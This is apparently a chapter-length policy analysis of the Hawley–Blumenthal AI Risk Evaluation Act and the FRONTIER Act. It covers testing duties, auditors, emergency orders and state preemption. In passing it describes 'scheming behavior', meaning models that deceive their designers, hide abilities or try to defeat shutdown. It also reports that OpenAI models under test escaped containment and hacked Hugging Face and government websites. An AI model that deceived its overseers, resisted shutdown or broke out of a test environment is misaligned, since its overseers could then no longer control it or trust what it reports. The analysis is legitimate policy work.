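On September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed California's SB 53, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would have the Energy Department test models and would require companies to supply the materials, whereas SB 53 relies on companies to assess their own models and publish the results. In 2023 the two senators had asked for much more, proposing that advanced models be licensed. The bill has no preemption clause, so it would leave state laws in place.

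### What developers would have to hand over

The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature like an ordinary bill. Biometric Update presented this procedure as a way to keep the threshold up to date as training methods improve. The procedure adds little, because Congress could amend the threshold anyway.

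The bill applies to developers of any size. It covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use, and a company is covered once it takes steps to start a training run. A startup that heavily retrained a large company's free model would therefore have the same duties as the large company.

Every covered developer would have to take part in a new Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program and hand over, on request, whatever the program needed, which might include the model's code, training data, weights and architecture. This is far more than SB 53 requires, and more than Romney's bill would have required, under which developers would have run the government's tests themselves and sent in the results. With the weights, evaluators could retrain a model to stop refusing requests and find out what a thief could do with it, whereas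 chatting with the model only shows how it behaves with its safeguards on.

The department would have 90 days to set up the program. It would offer standardized, classified tests in which red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers would try to get around each model's safeguards. Where feasible, it would also bring in outside assessors. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks. Within 360 days, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and would update it every year. The plan would cover licensing, certification and automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

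A developer that withheld materials, or released a model without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Romney's bill and the FRONTIER Act use the same figure as a maximum. According to Biometric Update, the amount would stop even the largest companies from treating fines as a cost of doing business. That is doubtful if the fine stays at the minimum, which comes to $365 million a year, or less than 2 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. But the bill sets no upper limit, and even the minimum could bankrupt a startup within weeks.

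### Participation as the condition of release

The bill prohibits developers from deploying a covered model unless they are participating in the program and have supplied what the department requested. It does not require the model to pass any test. If the department's testers found that a model gave working instructions for making a nerve agent, the developer would get a report describing the problem but could release the model the same day without violating the bill. Under Romney's bill, a federal official could have prohibited the release.

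News coverage often made the bill sound stricter than it was. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that no model could go on sale until it met the bill's "required safety criteria," but the text contains no such criteria. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) described a requirement of "testing and approval before deployment." It also quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI."

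Ball's phrase goes beyond the text, but gaps in the drafting give it some basis. The bill doesn't define "participate," set a deadline for the department's tests, or provide for an appeal. An Energy Secretary could decide that a developer has not participated until testing is complete, or could keep requesting materials. Few companies would release a model and risk $1 million a day while they argued the point in court. A time limit like the 90 days in Romney's bill would remove most of this danger.

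If the department used the bill as written, the bill would mainly give Congress information about what the models could do, gathered by people with no stake in selling them. A written federal warning might also make companies more cautious, because a developer that ignored one would struggle to persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care. But the tests would be classified, so a victim's lawyers might never see the warning.

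The public might not learn much either. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2025), the sponsors promised "real transparency," and Blumenthal said the program would inform the public. The bill provides for reports to developers and to Congress but does not require anyone to publish them. SB 53 is stronger in this respect, although the information it makes public comes from the companies themselves.

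### Scheming, jobs and civil liberties

The program would collect data on the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident," which the bill defines broadly. The term covers loss of control, weaponization by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, and threats to critical infrastructure. It also covers "scheming behavior," in which a model deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding its abilities or trying to defeat a shutdown. Unsuccessful attempts count too. The department would look for deception even in tests designed to provoke it, a case that SB 53 leaves out.

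More unusually, the definition includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets." Read literally, the "and" means that a model would have to erode all three, which the sponsors probably did not intend. A larger problem is that a laboratory cannot observe such effects before it releases a model. Testers can measure whether a model prepares tax returns as well as an accountant, but not how many accountants will lose their jobs, which depends on prices, employers, and whether cheaper tax returns bring in more customers.

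These items help explain how the bill got its two sponsors. Both are former state attorneys general who have long criticized large technology companies, but their concerns differ. Hawley, a populist, presents AI as a threat to workers and promoted the bill by saying that Congress could not let American jobs come second to AI. Blumenthal treats AI as a consumer protection issue. He complained that AI companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without "basic due diligence and testing." The definition covers both men's concerns, as well as those of national security conservatives and people who fear losing control of AI.

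Adding a harm to this list is politically easy because the list only determines what the department would study. A senator who doubts that AI will destroy many jobs can still vote to collect data on the question. Hawley and Blumenthal might find it much harder to agree on a law restricting models likely to replace workers, and their bill postpones that argument until the department reports.

The bill's breadth is also a drawback, because testing for weapons risks and testing for effects on employment require different specialists, and the bill does not say which should come first. Reason magazine called fears of imminent job losses overblown. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) cited an estimate of 85,000 job cuts due to AI so far that year, a small number in a workforce of roughly 170 million. Neither source establishes how large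 the effect will become, which is a fair reason to study it, though the Labor Department might be better placed to do so.

### Superintelligence and nationalization

The bill also asks the department to help Congress judge whether AI could become "artificial superintelligence." A system would qualify if it could do three things, or if someone could easily modify it to do them:

- work autonomously for long stretches toward broad goals
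- match or exceed human performance in most areas of thinking
- potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control

This is a lower standard than the usual one, since writers on the subject generally reserve the word for systems far beyond human ability.

If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the program would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures." The clause would only require officials to draft proposals. Congress would have to pass another law before the government could take over a company or carry out any other proposal.

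Reason called the clause ominous. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supportive analysis, praised it as a sign that the senators took superintelligence seriously. It is unusual for a Republican to sponsor a bill that mentions nationalizing an industry, but the idea of a government stake in AI companies has since gained unexpected supporters. By June 2026, Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed acquiring shares in major AI companies, and Sam Altman had suggested that OpenAI might give up some shares voluntarily, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

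### Objections to the bill

Patrick Coyle, who writes the blog Chemical Facility Security News, accepted that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate AI. But Coyle (2025), in *Review*, argued that a duty to hand over information, backed by fines, amounts to regulation in practice and would certainly grow into more. He is right that it could lead to more, since the bill orders the department to recommend a permanent system. Hawley has called the bill "pretty modest," which is accurate about its controls on release but less accurate about its demand for weights and training data.

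Coyle also noted that the bill does not stop the department from sharing what it receives, on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The risk from records requests is smaller than he suggests, because that act already exempts trade secrets and classified material.

Theft is a more serious problem. If the department asked for every frontier model's weights, a single break-in could expose them all, and the bill sets no security standard for storing them. AI companies have disclosed that their own models hacked government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But the department has guarded nuclear weapons designs for decades, and a classified network is harder to break into than a public website. The bill also lets the department request only what it needs, so its staff could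 test a model on the developer's own computers, and Congress could make that the default.

For open models, the bill counts publishing the weights as deployment. Developers could comply fairly easily before release, since they have little reason to withhold weights from the Energy Department that they are about to make public. Testing is most useful before release because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The heavier burden would fall on small companies that later make substantial modifications to the model. A foreign laboratory could post weights online and ignore the bill, and the department would have trouble collecting a fine from it.

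It is uncertain whether the department could do the work. Biometric Update noted that it runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and has deep experience in national security research. But the bill provides no new money, while Romney's would have authorized $50 million. If Epoch AI's main projection is right, about 30 models will have crossed the threshold by the start of 2027, and the department would have to attack each one as skillfully as a sophisticated adversary would. The Commerce Department already has a body that tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the bill does not specify how CAISI and the Energy Department would divide the work.

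The bill's definition of loss of control is too loose. It includes any case in which a model "behaves contrary to its instruction" or operates beyond the scope its designers intended. A chatbot that writes 150 words when a user asked for 100 would meet the first condition. The definition's last item covers behavior that is "otherwise" unpredictable and harmful to humanity. A court might infer from that word that the earlier items also require harm, but the text doesn't clearly support that. For now the consequences would be limited, because the bill does not fine developers for loss of control. A count of incidents that mixed trivial errors with real escapes would still mislead Congress, and the definition would do more damage if a later law used it to decide which models to ban.

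### The 2026 letter and the informal tests

Almost a year after introducing the bill, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders to hold a vote on it. Solender reported their letter on September 15, 2026, shortly after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly about the dangers of their companies' products. The senators wrote that swarms of AI agents hacking into public websites had removed any lingering doubt about the damage such agents could do. They added that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

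Those incidents are good evidence that the danger is real, but the bill addresses them poorly. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face, so the bill's ban on deployment would not have applied. The bill also defines "adverse AI incident" at length but does not require anyone to report one. Biometric Update noted in 2025 that Daniel Ho of Stanford's AI institute had urged lawmakers to combine testing before release with incident reporting, so that the government could respond when something went wrong.

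MIRI had also identified this weakness in November 2025, when it criticized the bill for not requiring disclosure before a company trained a model or used it internally. The criticism is slightly overstated, because a company becomes a covered developer when it prepares to start training, and the department could demand its materials from then on. But officials would first have to know about the training run, and the bill does not require the company to tell them.

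In September 2026 Hawley gave Roll Call another reason for the bill. He said the administration was already doing "some of this informally," which he welcomed, but added, "I'd like to put a little more process around it." Transformer reported that Trump had signed an executive order in June that set up a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them.

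Hawley's argument is a good one, because a voluntary system lasts only while companies cooperate and the president wants it, while a statute would bind every developer and outlast the administration. Businesses might also benefit. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent to the administration that August and released by Senator Gillibrand's office, argued that a predictable process for evaluating models "requires a statutory framework" and that clear rules would preserve incentives to build American models. S. 2938 would create the legal duty, but it would provide little predictability because it has no deadlines or appeal.

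The request did not lead to a vote that month. Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that would last until after the November election. At a hearing Hawley chaired on September 30, Blumenthal was still urging colleagues to support the bill. Most of the other Republicans on the panel emphasized competition with China, according to Roll Call. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged fears about the technology but said the country had to keep innovating.

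The bill had made some progress in March, when Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor. She chairs a subcommittee of the Commerce Committee, which has the bill. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might give the bill enough influence to get a hearing, though opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. Blackburn also put a testing program with the same name into her own draft law on AI that month, according to her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Her draft would pair the program with the single national rulebook that Trump wanted. S. 2938 has no such rulebook to offer Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, who has pressed for federal rules to head off a patchwork of state laws and was working on a different bill with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar.

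### Bills on product liability and whistleblowers

Three narrower bills with overlapping sponsors cover matters that S. 2938 leaves out. The day after introducing S. 2938, Hawley joined Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in introducing the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people could sue over the harm they cause. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

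The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for harm, including emotional distress, caused by their failure to take reasonable care, according to Reason. The article linked the bill to two lawsuits over teenagers who killed themselves after forming intimate relationships with chatbots. The bill is designed for injuries to individuals, where a victim can identify the product and a company can afford to pay. It would do less about a catastrophe, which could cost more than any developer owns, although the threat of lawsuits might still make companies more careful. Reason objected that both of Hawley's bills would divert time and money from keeping America's lead in AI.

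A year later, Hawley returned to liability, introducing a bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking by those agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Unlike the testing bill, this one would apply directly to an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

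The Energy Department can only request materials it knows about, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help it learn of others. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties, including Hawley and Blackburn. It would bar companies from retaliating against employees or contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger need not involve a broken law, so the bill would protect many people whom SB 53's special protection leaves out. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department did not decide in time. Jay Obernolte, who later wrote the FRONTIER Act, introduced the House version with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat.

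## The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925. It would replace some state AI laws with federal duties on developers, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would leave state laws in place. The ten-year moratorium of 2025 included no such federal duties. The FRONTIER Act began as one part of a much longer draft.

### The Great American AI Act

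On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which members publish to collect comments before formally introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Four colleagues, two from each party, joined them, and all six later sponsored the FRONTIER Act. ArcaMax reported that the draft came days after President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

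The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page draft, went well beyond catastrophic risk, with sections on AI education, layoff notices, the impersonation of federal officials and liquid cooling. Its first title dealt with frontier models. Large developers (those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year) would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The Commerce Department's CAISI would have overseen the system. Another section would have protected whistleblowers from retaliation.

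In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* called this narrower than the 2025 moratorium. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override state laws such as Illinois's SB 315. That claim is hard to reconcile with the section's heading, "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development." The draft was most likely to override the frontier laws in Illinois, California and New York, because they regulate how companies assess the models they develop.

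Labor unions and consumer advocates joined the House Democratic Commission on AI in opposing the draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI." The two complaints reinforce each other because the weaker the federal rules are, the more the public loses when state rules disappear.

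The sponsors then introduced only the part on frontier oversight. They dropped the titles on workforce, cybersecurity and research, along with CAISI's new legal status and the protection for whistleblowers. These cuts helped them get from draft to bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called fast for Congress on any subject.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the last of these cuts, saying that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. Employees, like any member of the public, could report critical safety incidents through the bill's confidential channel. But that channel does not cover violations of the act, officials would not have to review reports from the public, and the bill would not stop a company from firing an employee who sends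 one. Chuck Grassley's whistleblower bill would supply most of the missing protection if Congress passed both.

### Three tiers of developer

The bill covers only companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The House text assigns these companies to tiers based on their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of their affiliates. A company must meet both the revenue and spending tests to enter a higher tier, and each higher tier adds duties to those of the tiers below.

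| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | A public report on each new model, and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A frontier AI framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) |

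Revenue from any business counts, so Google and Meta would be in the top tier whether or not their models made money. The spending test counts training, security and evaluation, among other things, and includes some laboratories that SB 53's revenue test does not. A company that had spent $2 billion on AI and sold $60 million of services in three years would be a large developer under the bill, but its revenue would be far below California's threshold.

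A laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would still be in the lowest tier, so it would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor. The exception has no obvious basis in risk, since a model can be stolen or escape even if its developer has never sold it.

Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the sponsors, said that the bill covers only a "handful of companies," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That describes the top tier well, but the lowest tier may be much larger, because the bill adds the computation of the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning. Under a literal reading, a startup that did a little extra training on a downloaded frontier model might become a frontier developer. It would then have to publish a report on the modified model and could be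 fined up to $1 million a day if it didn't. A minimum amount of fine-tuning, like the one in SB 1047, would make clear whether such a startup is covered.

A developer must publish its report on a new model no later than it releases the model. The report describes the model's intended uses and restrictions, any assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and how far outsiders took part in those assessments. The developer may not knowingly give a false impression about any of these subjects.

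Incident reports are due within 72 hours. Reportable incidents include theft of a model's weights, even if nobody has been hurt, and loss of control, which the bill does not define. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as loss of control, since OpenAI's models had left the sealed environment in which the company was testing them. The only test behavior the bill excludes is deception in a test designed to provoke it. The June draft would have clearly covered the attack, because it also counted any failure of a model's "risk-mitigation measures." The sponsors had a reason to drop that item, since it might have required a report each time a user got around a chatbot's safeguards, which happens all the time.

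The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework would have to cover nine topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous and the security of unreleased weights. California's SB 53 largely lets companies decide what to write on such topics, but under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements and would review them every year. Depending on who wrote them, these requirements could be much stricter than California's or hardly stricter at all.

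An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework. Neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would get access to the company's records, systems and staff. The company would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The official in charge would be an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill creates this position in one sentence of its definitions, and the Secretary of Commerce would fill it without a Senate vote. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, pointed out that the bill never mentions CAISI, which would have done most of this work under the draft. It also cited recent departures as grounds for pessimism about CAISI, but expressed doubt that a new office would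 do better.

The bill lets the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. It authorizes no funds for the rest of the work, including writing rules on frameworks, licensing IVOs and reviewing every incident report from a developer. If this left officials short of staff, they could meet the deadlines most easily by copying what companies already do.

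### From an IVO's report to a referral

The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its plan, while an IVO assesses whether the plan and the company's other safeguards are good enough. The draft would have combined the two in a single review every six months for every company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The bill separates them and reserves the IVO for very large developers.

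To get a license, an organization would need to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. Fathom, a group that welcomed the bill, hopes for a competitive market of such verifiers.

Competition among IVOs might improve their methods, but it could also reward leniency, because each developer would choose its own IVO. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and some shopped for a favorable rating. To guard against this, the bill would revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. It would also allow the Under Secretary to order an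 extra assessment at any time and require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on how independent the verifiers were. The bill explicitly bans result-dependent fees for compliance auditors, but it leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to later regulations.

The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organizations would take the work, since one mistake could bankrupt them. But the only penalty for an IVO that was merely careless would be losing its license.

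Suppose an IVO finds on March 1 that a company's tests for biological weapons risk are too weak. The IVO sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot suppress it. By March 15, the company must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or plans to do about the recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days, until March 22, to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate. By March 31, the company must send the opinion to the Under Secretary with a summary of the main findings, and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

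The next full report would be due within six months. If the IVO learned before then that a model had gained a dangerous new ability, and concluded that its earlier findings no longer held, it would have seven days from that conclusion to issue a supplemental report. The company would have seven days to respond, and the IVO would have another seven to assess the response. The report, response and assessment would all have to reach the Under Secretary within 21 days after the company received the report.

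The process is weakest if the company declines to fix the problem. The bill does not clearly require a company to carry out the IVO's recommendations, or to keep a model off the market until it has. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license," but that phrase may refer only to the IVOs. An IVO may refer violations to the U.S. attorney general and to state attorneys general who have signed up to receive referrals. The violations that carry fines include missing a deadline, refusing access and misrepresenting the facts.

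An IVO must report to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary can then consider an emergency order. In less urgent cases, a company could publish a critical report, receive a negative opinion and keep selling the model. This would be legally risky, because anyone the model later harmed could use the report as evidence.

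The first assessments might also come late. A very large developer would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client. If the regulations took the full 180 days and a license followed at once, the deadline would fall about 18 months after the bill became law. If nobody qualified for a license, very large developers would never have to hire an IVO.

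### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

An IVO has to judge whether a company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how large and how probable both are.

The result can depend heavily on an IVO's estimates. Suppose an IVO thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a model will help cause an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year. At $13 million a life, roughly the figure the Department of Transportation uses to evaluate safety rules, the expected loss is $130 million a year. A model worth $1 billion a year to its users would pass easily. If a second IVO put the chance at 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $13 billion a year, and the same model would fail.

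Nobody can now measure the probability of such an attack to within a factor of 100, so two competent IVOs might well disagree by that much, and the company could hire the more optimistic one. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they can count side effects in trials. The bill orders the Under Secretary to write minimum requirements for assessments, and the Under Secretary could reduce such disagreement by including common methods in them.

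The test would have a second weakness even if everyone agreed on the numbers. It compares total benefits with total risk, so a model can pass when the company could cheaply make it safer. In the first example, a $1 million filter that halved the risk would prevent $65 million of expected harm a year. The model would pass without the filter, and the IVO is supposed to recommend only corrections that are necessary to pass. A duty of reasonable care would probably require the filter, because courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent.

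The definition also does not specify whose benefits count. A model mostly benefits its users and owners, while an epidemic would kill people who had never used it. The bill does not state whether an IVO should compare a new model with having no model or with a safer one already on sale. The second comparison would be much stricter, since a new model might add only a small benefit and a large new risk.

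The law has to weigh risks against benefits unless it demands zero risk, a standard no useful general-purpose model could meet. Safeguards can also reduce those benefits. For example, refusing all questions about viruses would make a model safer but useless to people developing vaccines. The test also gets stricter as the possible disaster gets larger. At a 1 in 1,000 chance of 300 million deaths, the expected loss is about $3.9 trillion a year, which hardly any product could justify. A better rule would keep the comparison and also require precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

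### Emergency orders

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model from a developer in any of the three tiers if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order can halt training and internal use as well as release, so one could have applied to the models that attacked Hugging Face. An order can also be narrow, for example by cutting off one group of customers.

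The Secretary's first order is provisional and needs only a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides there is no time. The written finding of danger that CFO Dive reported is required only for a final order.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on June 1. The company has until June 11 to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, by July 11 at the latest. The order lapses after 45 days, on July 16, unless the Secretary has issued a final order by then. If the company requested its hearing on June 1, it would get a decision by July 1, and the order would lapse a week after that decision. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

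The Commerce Department holds the hearing, so it would be judging its own order. It has to show the company the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. A court may block a provisional order only on the ground that the law itself is unconstitutional, and ordinary court review begins only after a final order. If the Secretary shut down a model by mistake and let the provisional order lapse, the company could lose 45 days of business without a judge ever ruling on the evidence.

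A danger that could kill thousands of people within days may justify that delay, since a judge who wrongly suspended an order could not undo any resulting deaths. The argument gets weaker as the weeks pass. A judge could review the evidence privately after, say, ten days, while the order stayed in force.

The Secretary can renew a 90-day final order as often as necessary, but must make a new finding based on current facts each time. The company can challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum elsewhere in the bill. A person who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

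Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output, so a company can't avoid the order by making a small change and renaming the model. An order would have little effect on the use of an open model, because it binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but probably not a stranger running a downloaded copy.

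The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance of disaster. Read literally, this requires the chance to exist now, but the disaster itself could be years away. A court might still apply the ordinary meaning of "imminent." Congress could settle the matter by requiring that the harm be likely within a stated period.

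Section 8 would also be the only means by which any federal official, "including the President," could restrict a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other statute would authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to this section. A developer could sue to stop an official who violated this limit.

This clause protects companies from improvised orders that lack deadlines, written reasons or a hearing. It would matter most to a company that had quarreled with the administration, because a president could not call its models catastrophic and shut them down under a vague emergency power. However, the clause covers actions taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of imminent catastrophic risk, so an official who cited another reason, such as trade policy or ordinary espionage, might avoid it. A court would then have to decide whether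 that was the real reason.

Giving the power to one department also carries some risk. If the FBI or the military discovered that a model was about to cause a disaster, they would need the Commerce Secretary to act, unless they had separate grounds to intervene, such as evidence of a crime. The Secretary can issue a provisional order very quickly, so this should cause little delay if the Secretary agrees. If the Secretary disagrees, no other official can directly overrule the decision under the clause, though the president could dismiss the Secretary and appoint someone more willing.

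### What section 9 takes from the states

Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing, or incident reporting. The draft's ban was broader but would have ended after three years. Section 9 as introduced has no end date, although some press reports give it the same three-year limit.

Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the "narrower preemption" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced. The preemption is narrower in subject, but its permanence could matter more. Under a three-year limit, states would regain their powers unless Congress acted. Because this preemption is permanent, the federal rules would stay in place if Congress deadlocked, even if they became outdated, and companies that liked them would only have to block changes.

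The word "new" makes the section's scope uncertain. It might mean obligations that a state creates after the bill becomes law, which would leave SB 53 in force, or any obligation beyond the federal ones. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan supports the second reading by listing SB 53 among the laws the section is meant to displace. So does the section's text, which forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as adopt them. California could reply that courts follow a statute's text over its sponsors' summary. Stating a cutoff date in the bill could avoid years of litigation.

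If section 9 does displace existing state laws, it could leave a temporary gap in the rules. The section has no delayed start date, so it would take effect when the bill became law. Large developers would then have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up an incident reporting system. California might be unable to enforce its own rules on either subject in the meantime. Congress could fix this by keeping each state rule in force until the federal rule that replaces it begins to apply.

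The bill leaves a lasting gap for smaller models. The federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations, but section 9 limits state regulation of AI developers whatever the size of their models. If a small model trained on genetic data turned out to be good at designing viruses, the bill would impose no duties on its developer, and states could not require the developer to disclose its safety tests or hire an auditor. Newsom warned of this kind of model when he vetoed SB 1047. The ban on state incident-reporting rules is also wider than the federal reporting duty. It covers safety and security incidents in general, so California could not respond to the Hugging Face attack by requiring developers to report smaller escapes.

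States would keep many of their powers over AI. They could still apply general laws, such as those on negligence and fraud, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own agencies' use of AI. They might also be able to forbid the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as New York's legislature first tried to do, because a duty of care falls outside the three areas. It would be odd for states to lose the power to require a safety report but keep the power to prohibit a release, and a developer would probably argue that such a prohibition conflicts with the federal system as a whole.

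State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal rules. Those who signed up would receive incident reports and IVO assessments, and could sue for fines of up to $1 million a day. This would be valuable to a state whose attorney general was willing to act when the federal government was not. However, the U.S. attorney general could take over by suing over the same violation, which would bar a new state case and pause an existing one. State attorneys general also could not make up for weak federal requirements, because they could sue only over violations of those requirements.

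Scott Peters, who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, welcomed the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to fifty sets of state rules, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill improved on the draft but still needed critical changes, and called its preemption of state safeguards controversial. The case for one national rule is strongest for frameworks and audits of the largest companies, where the bill provides a federal substitute that is arguably tougher than SB 53, and weakest for small models, where it removes state authority without providing a substitute.

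### Trahan's revisions

OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed breaches that their own models had caused, which soon exposed weaknesses in the bill. Trahan then called for hearings and said, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," CFO Dive reported. The framework's nine topics include protecting weights from theft, but none deals specifically with keeping a model inside its test environment. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) describes Suhas Subramanyam's proposed language on containment, which would fill that gap. The bill was still in committee in September, according to the bill tracker LegiScan.

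On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The biggest change would make federal rules a floor, so California could keep the stricter provisions of SB 53 and add to them. This would answer most of the objections to section 9, including the one about permanence, because states could act whenever the federal rules fell behind.

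Trahan also proposed a new office to run the system, most of which the original bill assigns to one official, the Under Secretary. The office would need a budget and technical staff to make much difference. Another revision would provide for orders requiring developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Without these orders, a company could receive a negative opinion from an IVO and carry on. The orders would also make the test of adequacy far more important, because an IVO's estimate of a tiny probability could help force a company to change its product. Companies would then have a stronger reason to look for a lenient IVO.

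The revised version would also widen incident reporting. That should bring in more warnings from incidents that fall short of a disaster, although the new office would have to sort the serious ones from the trivial. Because the federal requirements would be a floor, a state could require reports of any kind of incident the federal list left out.

Trahan announced the update as her own, and the change to a floor is hard for her Republican partner, Obernolte, to accept. He had promised developers "clear rules of the road" in July, and the sponsors had promised in their summary that uniform national standards would prevent a patchwork of state regulation. Under a floor, companies would get new federal duties without the single rulebook that had been their main reason to accept them. A compromise might keep the ceiling for the largest developers, whom the federal rules cover most fully, and let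 states regulate smaller ones.

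## The Senate talks of September 2026

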